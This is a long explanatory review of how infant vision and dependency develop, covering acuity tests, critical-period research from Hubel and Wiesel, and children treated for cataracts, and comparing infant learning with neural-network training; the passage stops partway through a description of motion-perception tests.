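# How long human infants need sight and care, and how their learning compares with a machine's

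## What a newborn can see and do, and the terms for comparing it with a machine

Human infants can see from birth, but badly, and they need care for many years. Psychologists and eye surgeons have studied how much early patterned vision (sight of shapes and edges, not just light and dark) a child needs for sight to develop normally. Other researchers have asked how long children need care, and what happens to those who go without it. More recently, machine-learning researchers have become interested in infants, because a toddler learns to recognise objects and use words from what looks like rather little experience. Some now train computer models on video from cameras that infants wear. Comparing infants with machines requires knowing what a healthy infant can see and do at each age, and what the machine-learning terms mean.

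### Sight from birth to school age

A newborn can fix its gaze on an object, follow it and focus on things close by, according to *Preparing for Life After Birth*, a review of the senses in newborn mammals. But *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development* (Maurer and Lewis, 2013) describes newborns as seeing only large, high-contrast things near the centre of view. Newborns also scan only part of what is there and mostly fail to combine the details into a whole object or face.

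Visual acuity is the finest detail that an eye and brain can resolve. Babies cannot read a letter chart, so researchers use the fact that they prefer looking at patterns to looking at plain surfaces. A tester shows the baby black-and-white stripes beside a grey patch of the same average brightness, and varies the width of the stripes. The narrowest stripes that the baby still prefers give its acuity in cycles per degree, the number of dark-and-light pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field (roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). By this test, a newborn's acuity is about 1 cycle per degree and an adult's about 40 (Ellemberg, Lewis and colleagues, 1999, *Development of spatial and temporal vision during childhood*). By six months, an adult's acuity is only about eight times the baby's.

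After that, progress is slower. *Synthesizing evidence about developmental patterns in human visual acuity*, which pools data on nearly 4,000 children in seven countries, estimates the gain at 0.47 cycles per degree a month up to age three, with both eyes open. A child who starts at 1 and gains at that rate reaches about 18 by the third birthday, less than half the adult figure. Ellemberg and colleagues tested 24 children at each age from four to seven and found adult acuity at six. An earlier study had found it at four, but its test was easier, with stronger contrast, brighter stripes and both eyes open. Together, these two studies suggest that children reach adult acuity on this kind of test at four to six years.

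Published acuity figures for newborns vary. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) gives an acuity below 20/600, meaning that a newborn must be within 20 feet to see what a typical adult sees at 600. This agrees with the stripe tests, since 20/600 is 1 cycle per degree if 20/20 is taken as the usual 30. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Infant Perception* gives 20/200 to 20/400. Acuity appears better still when measured with scalp electrodes, which pick up the brain's response to a pattern. *Assessment of Human Visual Acuity Using Visual Evoked Potential* lists one study in which infants went from 20/150 at two months to 20/20 by six months. Another study it lists compared scalp recordings with looking tests and found a fourfold difference at two months, which fell to a factor of about 1.4 by twelve months. The looking test is probably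 the better guide to what an infant can make use of, because it also requires the infant to turn its eyes, while a scalp recording shows only that the pattern reached the brain.

Contrast sensitivity, the ability to see small differences in brightness, takes longer to mature than acuity. Young infants need at least 50 times as much contrast as adults, even for stripes wide enough for them to see, according to Maurer, Ellemberg and Lewis (2006), in *Repeated measurements of contrast sensitivity reveal limits to visual plasticity*. If an adult can just make out stripes at 1 per cent contrast, such an infant would need at least 50 per cent. Peak sensitivity then rises about tenfold in the first year, but *Development of the spatial contrast sensitivity function (CSF) during childhood* finds no consensus on when the rise ends. Ellemberg and colleagues found that four-, five- and six-year-olds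 were still worse than adults at every stripe width tested, but seven-year-olds were not. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrast sensitivity approaches adult levels by four to six months, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Other reports put full maturity as late as 8 to 19 years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, compiled measurements from birth to age 25 for use in training computer vision, and also conclude that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity.

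Colour vision develops sooner, and although newborns detect very little colour, by six months infants perceive its main dimensions and sort it into categories (Skelton, Maule and Franklin, 2022, *Infant color perception*). Flicker perception matures even earlier, as Ellemberg and colleagues cite evidence that by three months infants can detect flicker at rates as high as adults can.

Infants begin to perceive depth from motion at about two months, from the small differences between the two eyes' images at about four months, and from the cues in a flat picture at about seven months. Braddick, in *Binocularity in infancy*, reports that the two eyes begin to work together between 10 and 16 weeks. Tests of behaviour and of brain response in the same infant give ages that agree to within about two weeks. Binocular depth perception then becomes finer, and reaches adult level only between six and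 nine years old, according to *Neuroimaging of amblyopia and binocular vision*.

Experience helps to set these dates. *Early-onset binocularity in preterm infants reveals experience-dependent visual development in humans* (2012) links the early onset of binocular vision in preterm babies to their extra time spent seeing. But in scans of infants as young as one day, *Development of visual cortex in human neonates* found the visual cortex already divided between a region that will later favour faces and one that will favour scenes and buildings.

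### Movement and first words

Infants first touch objects they reach for at about three months, guiding the arm by feeling where it is rather than by sight. Visual guidance develops over the next two months, and grasping comes later. Blumberg and Adolph, in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the cerebral cortex does not control movement at all in newborns. They attribute a newborn's movements to the brainstem and argue that control by the cortex emerges from about three to six months. Their best human evidence comes from strokes around the time of birth. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once, but in an infant the disabling effects typically do not appear for at least six months. The estimate of when the cortex takes control is less certain than the general claim, because it relies on experiments in rats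 and cats that nobody could perform on babies.

Looking tests depend on eye movements. If they are right that the newborn cortex cannot yet control these movements, that may be part of the reason why looking tests show much lower acuity than scalp recordings in the early months and catch up by the first birthday. The only support for this explanation is that the timing fits.

Sitting, crawling and walking have good international norms. The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 healthy children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Trained fieldworkers visited them every month in the first year and every two months in the second. The table gives the ages by which 1 per cent and 99 per cent of children had reached each milestone.

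| Milestone | 1st percentile (months) | 99th percentile (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Walking alone | 8.2 | 17.6 |

One healthy child may therefore walk alone more than nine months before another. Some children, 4.3 per cent, never crawled on hands and knees. A single "usual" age for each skill leaves out this variation. *Cognitive, motor, and visual development in healthy children* gives 6–7 months for sitting, 8–10 for crawling and 14–18 for walking, and the upper end of the walking range is later than the WHO's 99th percentile.

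Child-rearing customs also affect the age at which infants reach motor milestones. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (Chen and Monroy, 2026) reviews a study of 269 infants in Tajikistan, where families keep babies bound in a cradle called a gahvora for long stretches. These infants sat, crawled and walked late by WHO standards, yet Tajik four- and five-year-olds had motor skills comparable to those of American children. In a Jamaican community where caregivers massage and stretch their babies, infants sat and walked early. A late start in movement therefore need not leave a lasting deficit, at least when the child has plenty of practice afterwards. A lack of early sight is more likely to leave one, as children born with cataracts show.

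Most children say their first word around their first birthday, though many healthy children take months longer. They understand words before they can say them. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) describes how children learn object names slowly and with many errors at first, then often need only one example after a change at around 18 to 24 months. A two-year-old who hears the name of a green tractor working in a field will use that name for a red tractor, but not for a backhoe.

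### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several hundred categories. Each of its layers multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the new numbers to the next layer.

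The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. In training, the program compares each output with the correct one and computes a single number, the loss *L*, that is larger the worse the error. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

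Here η is the step size. Learning consists entirely of repeating these small corrections over many examples. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, a standard network trained on 1.5 million images in 565 categories reached about 63 per cent accuracy.

Every image used to train that network was labelled with the right category, which makes this supervised learning. In self-supervised learning, the system predicts hidden parts of its own input, so people don't need to supply answers. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text, which the text itself provides. A common variant for images trains the network to give the same internal description to two altered copies of one picture, such as a crop and a recoloured version. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies self-supervised training to videos blurred and drained of colour to match an infant's sight.

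Pretraining is the first, general phase of training, before developers adapt a model to particular tasks. It can use labeled or unlabeled data, although for language models it is self-supervised.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. In a lecture, *Modelling Infant Development*, O'Doherty (2026) compares two models. One learned from 61 hours of video from a single child's head camera, which yielded 37,500 transcribed utterances paired with video frames. The other learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, about 10,000 times as many. The two models do not reach the same ability, so the first is not 10,000 times as sample-efficient.

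A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some conclusions over others before it has seen any data. In a network, it comes from the design, such as how the layers connect. In an infant, the layout of the visual cortex at one day old is a plausible example.

### Two meanings of supervision

In machine learning, supervision means training on examples with the right answers attached. In child-rearing, it means an adult watching over a child. Children have years of adult supervision but seldom get labelled answers, so the everyday remark that they learn "under supervision" is mostly false in the machine-learning sense.

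Smith and Slone report that people appear in the view of infants' head cameras at the same rate for newborns as for two-year-olds, which they find unsurprising because children of that age "cannot be left alone". Adults also name things for infants, and Chen and Monroy cite evidence that they name more of them when an infant is sitting up. But infants do a great deal of looking before they learn names. The objects most often in front of them at mealtimes at 8 to 10 months are ones whose names they typically learn only after their first birthday. In contrast, Lu and colleagues trained their network with a label for every image from the start.

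An adult who hands a child a toy, or responds when a toddler carries one across the room, supplies no label but changes what the child sees and hears next. Neither kind of training described above has an obvious counterpart to this, so it would be premature to conclude that a child is a self-supervised learner with a few labels added at the end.

### Three questions about how long a child needs

People who ask how long a child "needs" to learn often confuse three questions: how long input must last for an ability to develop normally, how much input a child receives, and how long a child depends on others.

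How long an infant needs a given input depends on sensitive periods, which are spans of development in which experience, or its absence, has an unusually strong and lasting effect. A critical period is a sensitive period with a firm end, after which the child cannot make up for the missing experience. In vision, sensitivity to experience mostly tapers off, and some adults with poor sight in one eye since childhood still improve with training, so "sensitive" is usually the safer word.

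Even a single ability can have several such periods. For acuity, Maurer and Lewis distinguish the years in which visual input drives normal development (until age 5 to 7), the years in which losing that input can do lasting damage (until about 10), and the years in which recovery is possible (until somewhere between 5 and 9). A child's acuity may therefore reach adult level and still be vulnerable for several more years. Only the first few months seem to be critical for perceiving the overall direction of motion. *Critical periods re-examined*, a review of children treated for dense cataracts, concludes that the normal course of development does not predict when deprivation will do harm. We therefore have to learn how long a child needs sight from cases in which sight was missing, rather than from the ages at which healthy children reach adult acuity or contrast sensitivity.

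The input a child receives can be counted in waking hours, images or words. The popular claim that a four-year-old has taken in as much data as a large language model is based on such a count. Even if the count is right, the child may not have needed all that data, since much of it may have been repetition that taught the child nothing.

A six-year-old may see as sharply as an adult and still depend on others for many more years. Those extra years might serve some other kind of learning, or they might reflect how slowly a human body grows and how much work it takes to feed one. We cannot tell which from the timing of visual development.

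## The first questions and the animal experiments, 1688 to 1980

Before any surgeon had described in detail a patient who lacked early sight, philosophers asked what such a person would be missing. On 7 July 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist whose wife had gone blind in the first year of their marriage, wrote to the philosopher John Locke about a man born blind who had learned by touch to tell a globe from a cube. He asked whether the man, if he gained his sight, could tell which was which just by looking, and whether he would know by sight that he could not reach objects 20 or 1,000 feet away. Locke never replied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, Molyneux sent a simpler version without the distances in 1693, and Locke printed it the next year in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

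Molyneux and Locke both thought the answer was no. Molyneux reasoned that the blind man knows how the corner of a cube presses on his hand but has not yet learned how it looks. Locke agreed, though only about the man's first sight of the objects. George Berkeley went further and held that sight and touch have nothing in common until experience connects them. Leibniz answered yes, and wanted to allow the man time for his sight to recover. The timing they disagreed about turned out to be a practical problem. If you test the man at once, his eyes may not have healed, but if you wait, he may have learned the answer by handling things.

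### The cataract patients

The London surgeon William Cheselden gave the Royal Society the first published account of such a patient on 4 July 1728. He had treated a boy of 13 for cataracts by couching, which means pushing the clouded lens out of the path of the light with a needle. Before the operation the boy could tell day from night and, in strong light, could distinguish black, white and scarlet. *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman* reports that afterwards he thought everything he saw was touching his eyes, and he could not tell things apart by their shape. He kept forgetting which animal was the cat and which the dog. Ashamed to ask again, he caught the cat, felt it, looked at it hard and said that he would know it another time. About two months after the operation he realised that pictures represented solid objects, and was then surprised that they felt flat.

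Berkeley took this as support for his view. Voltaire, Diderot and others replied that the boy might have needed time to recover, or more practice at connecting sight with touch. Cheselden had not shown him a globe and a cube, so the case did not directly test Molyneux's question.

The report may also be unreliable. Leffler, Schwartz and Grzybowski, in *The Ophthalmologist*, identify the boy from a 1727 newspaper as Daniel Dolins, whose father knew Berkeley. Dolins's tutor said that the boy had been blind from the age of two, not from birth. If so, the most famous case in the debate was not a test of Molyneux's question. Both the tutor and another surgeon indicated that the boy's sight never improved. The three historians also suspect that Berkeley helped to write the report, but their evidence is thin: a misspelt signature, the use of "we" and a style that they find more like his. They also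 say that the report describes no visual task that the boy accomplished, which is hard to reconcile with the passage about the pictures.

Later surgeons reported more cases, and in 1932 Marius von Senden collected them in a book. He concluded from 66 patients that the newly sighted perceive space at once but learn to recognise shapes only slowly. In *Recovery from Early Blindness*, Gregory and Wallace (1963) print a letter in which he says he had never examined such a patient, before or after an operation. His conclusions could therefore be no more reliable than the surgeons' reports, and they complain that few of these reports describe detailed tests or make clear how much the patient could see before surgery.

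No patient was completely blind, because surgeons operate only when the retina still works. A cataract can also thicken in the first months or years of life, so a patient with a "congenital" cataract may have seen fairly well as a baby. Someone who recognised shapes soon after surgery might therefore have been drawing on early sight. Failure to recognise them might have been due to a poor image, because, as Gregory points out in *blindness, recovery from*, the early operations disturbed the eye's optics so much that the retina could not receive a useful image until the eye had healed.

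Gregory and Wallace studied a patient, known as S.B., who lost effective sight at about ten months and received corneal grafts at 52. Soon afterwards he could read numbers that he had previously known only by touch, apparently without any special learning. S.B. was not new to sight, however, so his case may suggest a yes to Molyneux's question but doesn't settle it. He had seen for ten months as a baby, and Gregory and Wallace found school records showing that at nine he could count fingers at one metre. His sister remembered that as a small child he could point roughly to large white objects. Gregory (2003) says that S.B. waited so long for the operation partly because his eyes were in poor condition and partly because von Senden's collection of older cases led the doctors to expect it to fail.

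The old reports are better evidence that long blindness does lasting harm. *Visual Outcomes in Delayed Ophthalmic Procedures After Early and Prolonged Childhood Blindness* (2025) reviews 11 patients who had very poor sight before their first birthday and were treated at 17 or later. Only about half reached 20/400 or better, and according to the review, the best acuity such a patient can reasonably expect is about 20/200. However, these patients lacked good sight through both infancy and the rest of childhood, so their results do not show how much of the harm came from the first year. Researchers did not run a controlled test of Molyneux's question until 2011, when newly sighted patients at first could not pick out by eye a shape they had just felt.

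### Chimpanzees reared in the dark

Experimenters could control what animals saw. In the 1940s the psychologist Austin Riesen reared two chimpanzees in darkness until they were 16 months old, apart from brief periods of light while keepers looked after them. When they came into the light, their pupils reacted normally, but they did not blink at an approaching object and did not recognise their feeding bottle until it touched them. A normally reared chimpanzee learned to avoid a large, boldly patterned disc after one or two mild electric shocks from it, but the two reared in darkness needed many more.

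Darkness removes light as well as pattern, so Riesen next compared three infant chimpanzees over their first seven months, and described them for general readers in *Arrested Vision* (1950). One lived in the dark. The second had an hour and a half of light a day through a white dome that let no shapes through, and the third had the same amount of ordinary patterned vision. The third animal's visual behaviour was about normal for its age, while the other two were badly impaired. On this evidence, a young chimpanzee needs patterned sight, not just light, but an hour and a half a day may be enough. With only one animal in each condition and no fine measure of acuity, that figure is only a rough indication.

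Riesen and his colleagues later found that long darkness had destroyed cells in the retinas of the first pair. Some of what had looked like slow learning probably resulted from this damage.

### Hebb's theory of slow first learning

The Canadian psychologist Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, used the evidence from Riesen's chimpanzees and von Senden's patients in a theory of how a baby learns to see. He accepted that a figure stands out from its background without learning, but he argued that a baby has to learn identity, which means seeing a triangle as a triangle, different from a square and the same in another place or colour.

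One of von Senden's patients practised telling squares from triangles for 13 days and still had to count the corners. Another learned to name an egg, a potato and a cube of sugar on sight, but could not name them in coloured light, or recognise the sugar when it hung from a thread against a new background. The quickest patient took about a month to approach normal perception of even a small set of objects.

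Hebb's explanation relied on a rule, now named after him, that the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. A baby looking at a triangle fixes on one corner, then another. For each corner, the cells that repeatedly fire together form a group, which Hebb called a cell assembly. The group can keep itself active for a moment after the eye has moved on. Maurer's *Hebb Lecture* describes three such assemblies forming slowly, one per corner, as the triangle's sides draw the eye from corner to corner. Eventually the assemblies become linked, and the child recognises the whole triangle at a glance, unaware of having learned to.

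He also used the theory to explain long childhoods. By his figures, a rat grows up in three months, a dog in six, a chimpanzee in ten years and a human in twenty. Hebb argued that first learning is itself slower in more intelligent species, though people usually attribute their long childhoods to slow physical growth. A human baby takes about six months to tell friend from enemy by sight and a chimpanzee about four, and Hebb thought that both spend much of that time learning. He suggested that a large brain has more internal activity for the senses to organise, so it learns slowly at first but can later grasp complicated relationships quickly.

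If Hebb was right, the brain needs part of the long period of human dependence for learning. But much of his evidence that first learning is slow came from patients and chimpanzees that had spent months or years without normal sight, and he assumed that they began roughly where a newborn does. He considered whether their eyes were faulty, but replied that, with enough practice, the patients came to generalise as other people do. That is a fair reply about recognising shapes, but it does not rule out other lasting damage, and the poor acuity of patients treated as adults suggests there was some.

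Newly hatched chicks also provide evidence against the idea that every shape must be learned by looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 experiment in which chicks lived in the dark with either pointed or smooth objects. As soon as the lights came on, they could pick out by sight the kind they had lived with. A chick can feed itself within about a day, so it may start with more working vision than a baby does.

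### Turing's child machine

In 1950, a year after Hebb's book, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed raising a machine the way people raise a child. His paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is better known for the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. Near the end, Turing (1950) asks how anyone could write a program good enough to play the game.

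Turing first estimated how much storage a machine would need. Published guesses for the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, or about 1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes. Turing favoured the lower end and thought that most of the capacity held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if playing the imitation game well took more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". That is half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

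He then worked out how long it would take to write that much by hand. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate sixty people, working steadily for fifty years and throwing nothing away, would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

The answer matches Turing's estimate of the storage needed. The sixty workers are the labour needed to program a machine without educating it, though they are sometimes mistaken for the labour needed to educate one. Turing wanted "some more expeditious method".

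Turing wrote that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He suggested programming only the initial state and supplying the rest. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. Educating the machine, he thought, would take about as much work as educating a child. He didn't expect anyone to get the child program right the first time, so experimenters would have to try one version, see how well it learned, and change it. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could try to fix it.

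Turing had tried teaching a simple machine by reward and punishment, and did not consider the experiment much of a success. He also argued that if the teacher can communicate only by reward or punishment, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each yes or no carries at most one bit, so identifying a letter of the alphabet takes about five. A child who had to learn a long poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing concluded that the machine must also have some "unemotional" channel, such as a language in which to take instructions.

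The notebook comparison is the weakest part of Turing's proposal, and he allowed that a designer might instead build in a complete system of logic. He gave no evidence about babies, and recordings made a decade later suggest that newborn animals' brains are not much like blank sheets. His general plan has lasted better. In 2025, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, traces the idea of a machine that "starts like a baby" back to Turing. But Tenenbaum wants the machine to begin with basic models of the world.

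### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, then at Harvard, began to measure how a lack of sight affects individual brain cells. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) credits this work with the idea of a critical period for vision. Hubel and Wiesel received a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize for the work.

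Hubel and Wiesel placed a fine electrode in an anaesthetised cat's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They moved bars and edges of light across a screen and listened for the cell beside the electrode to fire, testing each eye separately. In a normal cat, most cells in this area respond to lines at a particular angle, and about four in five respond to both eyes, though often more strongly to one.

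Next they stitched shut one eyelid of a kitten at about the age when its eyes would have opened, and left it closed for around three months. When they opened the eye and recorded from the cortex, only about 7 per cent of cells responded to it, compared with about 85 per cent normally. Almost all the rest responded only to the other eye. The closed eye still worked, and the relay cells between eye and cortex had shrunk but still largely worked, so most of the defect was in the cortex. A translucent cover, which let in light but no shapes, had much the same effect on the cortex as a stitched lid, so the defect there came from a lack of patterned vision.

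The same closure in an adult cat, for three months or more, did not change the cortex in this way. To find out when the sensitivity ended, Hubel and Wiesel closed one eye in cats of different ages, for different lengths of time, in a study published in 1970. Sensitivity appeared suddenly near the start of the fourth week, stayed high until some time between the sixth and eighth weeks, then declined and was gone by about the end of the third month. At the peak, three or four days of closure produced a marked shift, and six days had nearly as much effect as three months of closure from birth. Even in cats that had the use of both eyes for years afterwards, the cortical cells recovered very little, though the animals regained some sight in the deprived eye.

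The obvious explanation was disuse: a connection weakens when it carries no signals. To test this, the two men closed both eyes in kittens. If disuse alone caused the damage, most cells in the cortex should have stopped responding to either eye. Most still responded, though many did so abnormally and a sizeable minority did not respond at all. The damage was much less than the two men had expected from doubling the effect of one closed eye. Maimon and colleagues add that fewer cells than usual responded to both eyes. The kittens nevertheless behaved as if they were blind when their eyes were opened, so a responsive cortex was not enough for useful sight.

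Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the two eyes compete for cortical cells. A closed eye loses most of its connections to these cells if the other eye is open, and fewer if both are closed. They found something similar in kittens after cutting an eye muscle to create an artificial squint. Both eyes then received good patterned images, but not of the same thing at the same time. The share of cells that responded to both eyes fell from about 80 per cent to about 20, and most cells now responded to only one eye.

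Hebb's rule can account for all these results if we add an assumption. Suppose that one cell receives signals *x*₁ and *x*₂ from the two eyes, through connections of strength *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its response is

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and each connection grows in proportion to its own signal multiplied by the response:

Δ*w*₁ = η*x*₁*y* and Δ*w*₂ = η*x*₂*y*

where η is again the step size. The added assumption is that the cell can support only a fixed total, *w*₁ + *w*₂, so whatever one connection gains the other must lose. If the second eye is closed, *x*₂ is close to zero, *w*₁ grows and *w*₂ shrinks. If both are closed, neither grows much. With a squint both signals are strong but rarely coincide, so whichever eye starts slightly ahead drives the cell more often and tends to win it. When the eyes point at the same thing they fire together, and neither gains much on the other. Real cells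 are more complicated than this, and the fixed total is there to make the model work, but it shows how competition could arise without anything in the brain comparing the two eyes.

The anatomist Ray Guillery tested competition more directly in the early 1970s. He closed one eye of a kitten and destroyed a small patch of retina in the open one. Relay cells for the closed eye shrank as usual, except those serving the part of the visual field that the destroyed patch had covered. These cells had gone without patterned vision for just as long as their neighbours, so the difference would be hard to explain by disuse. They grew normally because they had no competition from the open eye.

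Hubel, Wiesel and Simon LeVay later made the competition visible in macaque monkeys. In a monkey's cortex, the inputs from the two eyes form alternating stripes of about equal width. The researchers injected one eye with a radioactive substance that nerve cells carried to the cortex, where it marked that eye's stripes. In monkeys with one eye closed from soon after birth, the open eye's stripes had widened and the closed eye's had narrowed by about as much. They published their full account in 1980.

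Hubel and Wiesel had also recorded from kittens about a week old that had never seen a pattern, and found cells that already responded to lines at particular angles and to both eyes. Later researchers argued about how many such cells there are and how finely tuned they are, but the kitten's cortex clearly starts with some organisation, which a lack of sight can then destroy. An animal that has spent months in the dark is therefore not in the same state as a newborn. Hebb may still have been right that babies learn to recognise shapes slowly, but the evidence from von Senden's patients and Riesen's chimpanzees could not establish it.

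These results mean that how long an infant needs sight can't be given as a single number of weeks. A few days without patterned vision in one eye can do a kitten great harm at five weeks old but none a few months later, and the harm also depends on what the other eye sees. These ages apply only to cats.

### One kitten walks, the other rides

Hubel and Wiesel varied what reached the eye. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein asked whether it also matters that an animal's own movements change what it sees. Riesen had already reported poor visual performance in kittens that had seen their surroundings but had little chance to move about in them. Those kittens had lacked both exercise and variety in what they saw, so Held and Hein designed an apparatus that gave two kittens nearly the same views while only one of them walked.

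They reared ten pairs of kittens. Most lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, then spent three hours a day in a cylinder with striped walls. In each pair, one kitten wore a harness at one end of a pivoted bar and could walk round. The other rode in a small box at the opposite end, and the bar moved it whenever the first kitten moved. This second kitten could move its head and legs, but its steps did not change where it went.

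After some days of this, the walkers stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a drop visible beneath part of it. The passengers did none of this reliably, and went to the deep side of the cliff about as often as the shallow one. But after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, they too behaved normally.

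The quick recovery shows that the passengers had not gone blind and had not missed a critical period. They seem to have lacked practice in connecting their own movements with the changes in view that followed. The passengers may instead have been bored or frightened and paid less attention. Hein and Held later answered part of this objection by letting the same kitten use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kitten could guide its movements with the eye it had used while walking but not with the other, although a frightened or listless kitten should have done badly with both. But Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens held still with moving toys to watch also learned to avoid a drop. Walking may therefore be a good way to make a kitten attend to depth, but not the only one.

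We should be careful about extending this result to babies, who are carried for months. They perceive depth before almost any of them can crawl, so they don't need to crawl or walk first. They do move their eyes, heads and hands, but Held and Hein did not test whether that is enough. They also did not measure acuity. Their result concerns the use of sight to guide the body, which an animal might learn late even if its acuity could develop only early.

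### What ends the critical period

Since the 1990s, research mainly on mice and rats has shown that the adult cortex does not simply lose its ability to change. The critical period opens as certain inhibitory cells mature. These cells contain the protein parvalbumin and quieten their neighbours. In 1998 Takao Hensch and colleagues studied mice that could not make enough of the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Closing one eye did not produce the usual shift in these mice until the researchers gave them a drug that strengthens GABA's effect.

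Other molecules then limit further change. A mesh of proteins and sugars, the perineuronal net, forms around many of the parvalbumin cells as the period ends. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved these nets with an enzyme in adult rats. Closing one eye then shifted the responses of cortical cells, as it does during the period. Proteins in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, also limit change. So does Lynx1, a protein that dampens the effect of the transmitter acetylcholine. Mice that lack Lynx1, or a receptor for the myelin proteins, remain sensitive to eye closure as adults.

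Visual experience, as well as age, helps end the critical period. A kitten reared in the dark is still sensitive to the closing of one eye at an age when a normally reared cat no longer is.

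## Children born with cataracts: how much early sight is needed, and when

Some babies are born with lenses so cloudy that the effect is similar to that of Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on kittens. A large, dense cataract lets light into the eye but scatters it, so no shapes reach the retina. A surgeon removes the clouded lens, and one to three weeks later, when the eye has healed, the baby starts wearing a contact lens to focus the light. Researchers therefore know almost to the day when patterned vision began.

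Daphne Maurer, Terri Lewis and their colleagues in Canada have followed children born with cataracts from the day of treatment, in some cases into adulthood. Those with cataracts in both eyes show what happens without early patterned vision. When only one eye has a cataract, it must also compete with the good eye. The team has also tested children who saw normally at first and developed cataracts months or years later, to learn whether early sight protects an ability when vision is later lost.

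### The first hour of sight

*Rapid Improvement in the Acuity of Infants After Visual Input* (1999) reports tests of 28 infants, 12 with cataracts in both eyes and 16 with a cataract in one, who were treated between one week and nine months of age. They were shown striped cards within ten minutes of their first focused sight. Their acuity was on average that of a newborn, and the typical infant needed stripes more than four times as wide as a normal baby of the same age would. The older babies did no better than the younger ones, so acuity doesn't improve simply because a baby gets older.

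The team tested the babies again after they had spent an hour awake with their new lenses. Acuity had risen to about the level of a normal six-week-old. It improved in 20 of the 24 eyes of infants treated for cataracts in both eyes, and in 12 of the 16 eyes of those treated for a cataract in one. To check whether the babies had simply got used to the test, the team covered one eye of six infants during the hour. Only the uncovered eyes improved. After a month, the average treated eye needed stripes only about twice as wide as normal, and by the first birthday most treated eyes were within the normal range.

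Maurer and Lewis infer that the visual cortex becomes more ready to respond before it receives input. They suggest that spontaneous activity in the retina, which helps to organise a cat's cortex before its eyes open, may do the same in a baby with cataracts. The speed of the improvement fits this idea, but nobody has recorded this retinal activity in such babies.

### Harm that appears only later

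*Critical periods re-examined* reports that deficits appeared as the children grew, although surgery by nine months had at first seemed to allow a full recovery. Their acuity stopped improving at about the second birthday, while that of children with normal eyes improved about fourfold between two and seven. Patients tested at ages 5 to 18 who had been born with cataracts in both eyes needed stripes about 3.5 times as wide as normal to see them. Even those who had missed only the first two months of sight had a lasting deficit.

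Maurer and her colleagues call this a sleeper effect, meaning that the harm from early deprivation shows only at the age when the damaged ability would normally appear. A baby with cataracts misses only the blurred view that any young infant has, but at age five the child still cannot see fine detail. The blurred view apparently prepares the cortex to process detail later.

The first few days of life may matter less, since some children whose visual deprivation ended before they were ten days old have reached 20/20 on a letter chart.

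Recovery also depends on how fine the detail is. Maurer and Lewis measured contrast sensitivity in treated children at 5 to 7 years old and again one or two years later. Sensitivity to wide stripes kept improving until about age nine, sometimes faster than in normal children, but sensitivity to narrow stripes did not improve after about five. Children who had had a cataract in one eye lost some sensitivity to medium and narrow stripes in that eye, probably because the good eye was still competing with it.

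### Motion and acuity

To find out when deprivation can damage acuity, the team studied children who had seen normally before their cataracts formed. Of 15 such patients, 13 lost patterned vision before the age of five, and every affected eye had abnormal acuity for stripes. The other two lost it after eleven and had normal acuity. Letter charts gave similar results in a group of 40 children who developed cataracts in both eyes between seven months and ten years of age. Of their 80 eyes, 77 had abnormal acuity, though the loss was generally milder when the cataracts formed later. These results suggest that deprivation can damage acuity until about the age of ten.

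Tests of global motion perception, the ability to see the overall direction in which many things are moving, give a very different result. A person watching a flock of birds, for example, can see that it is drifting south even though each bird moves in its own way. In the tests, the viewer watches a field of dots in which a certain percentage, called the coherence, move in the same direction and the rest move at random. Each dot lasts only a short time, so the viewer can't succeed by following one of them. The threshold is the lowest coherence at which the viewer can reliably name the direction.

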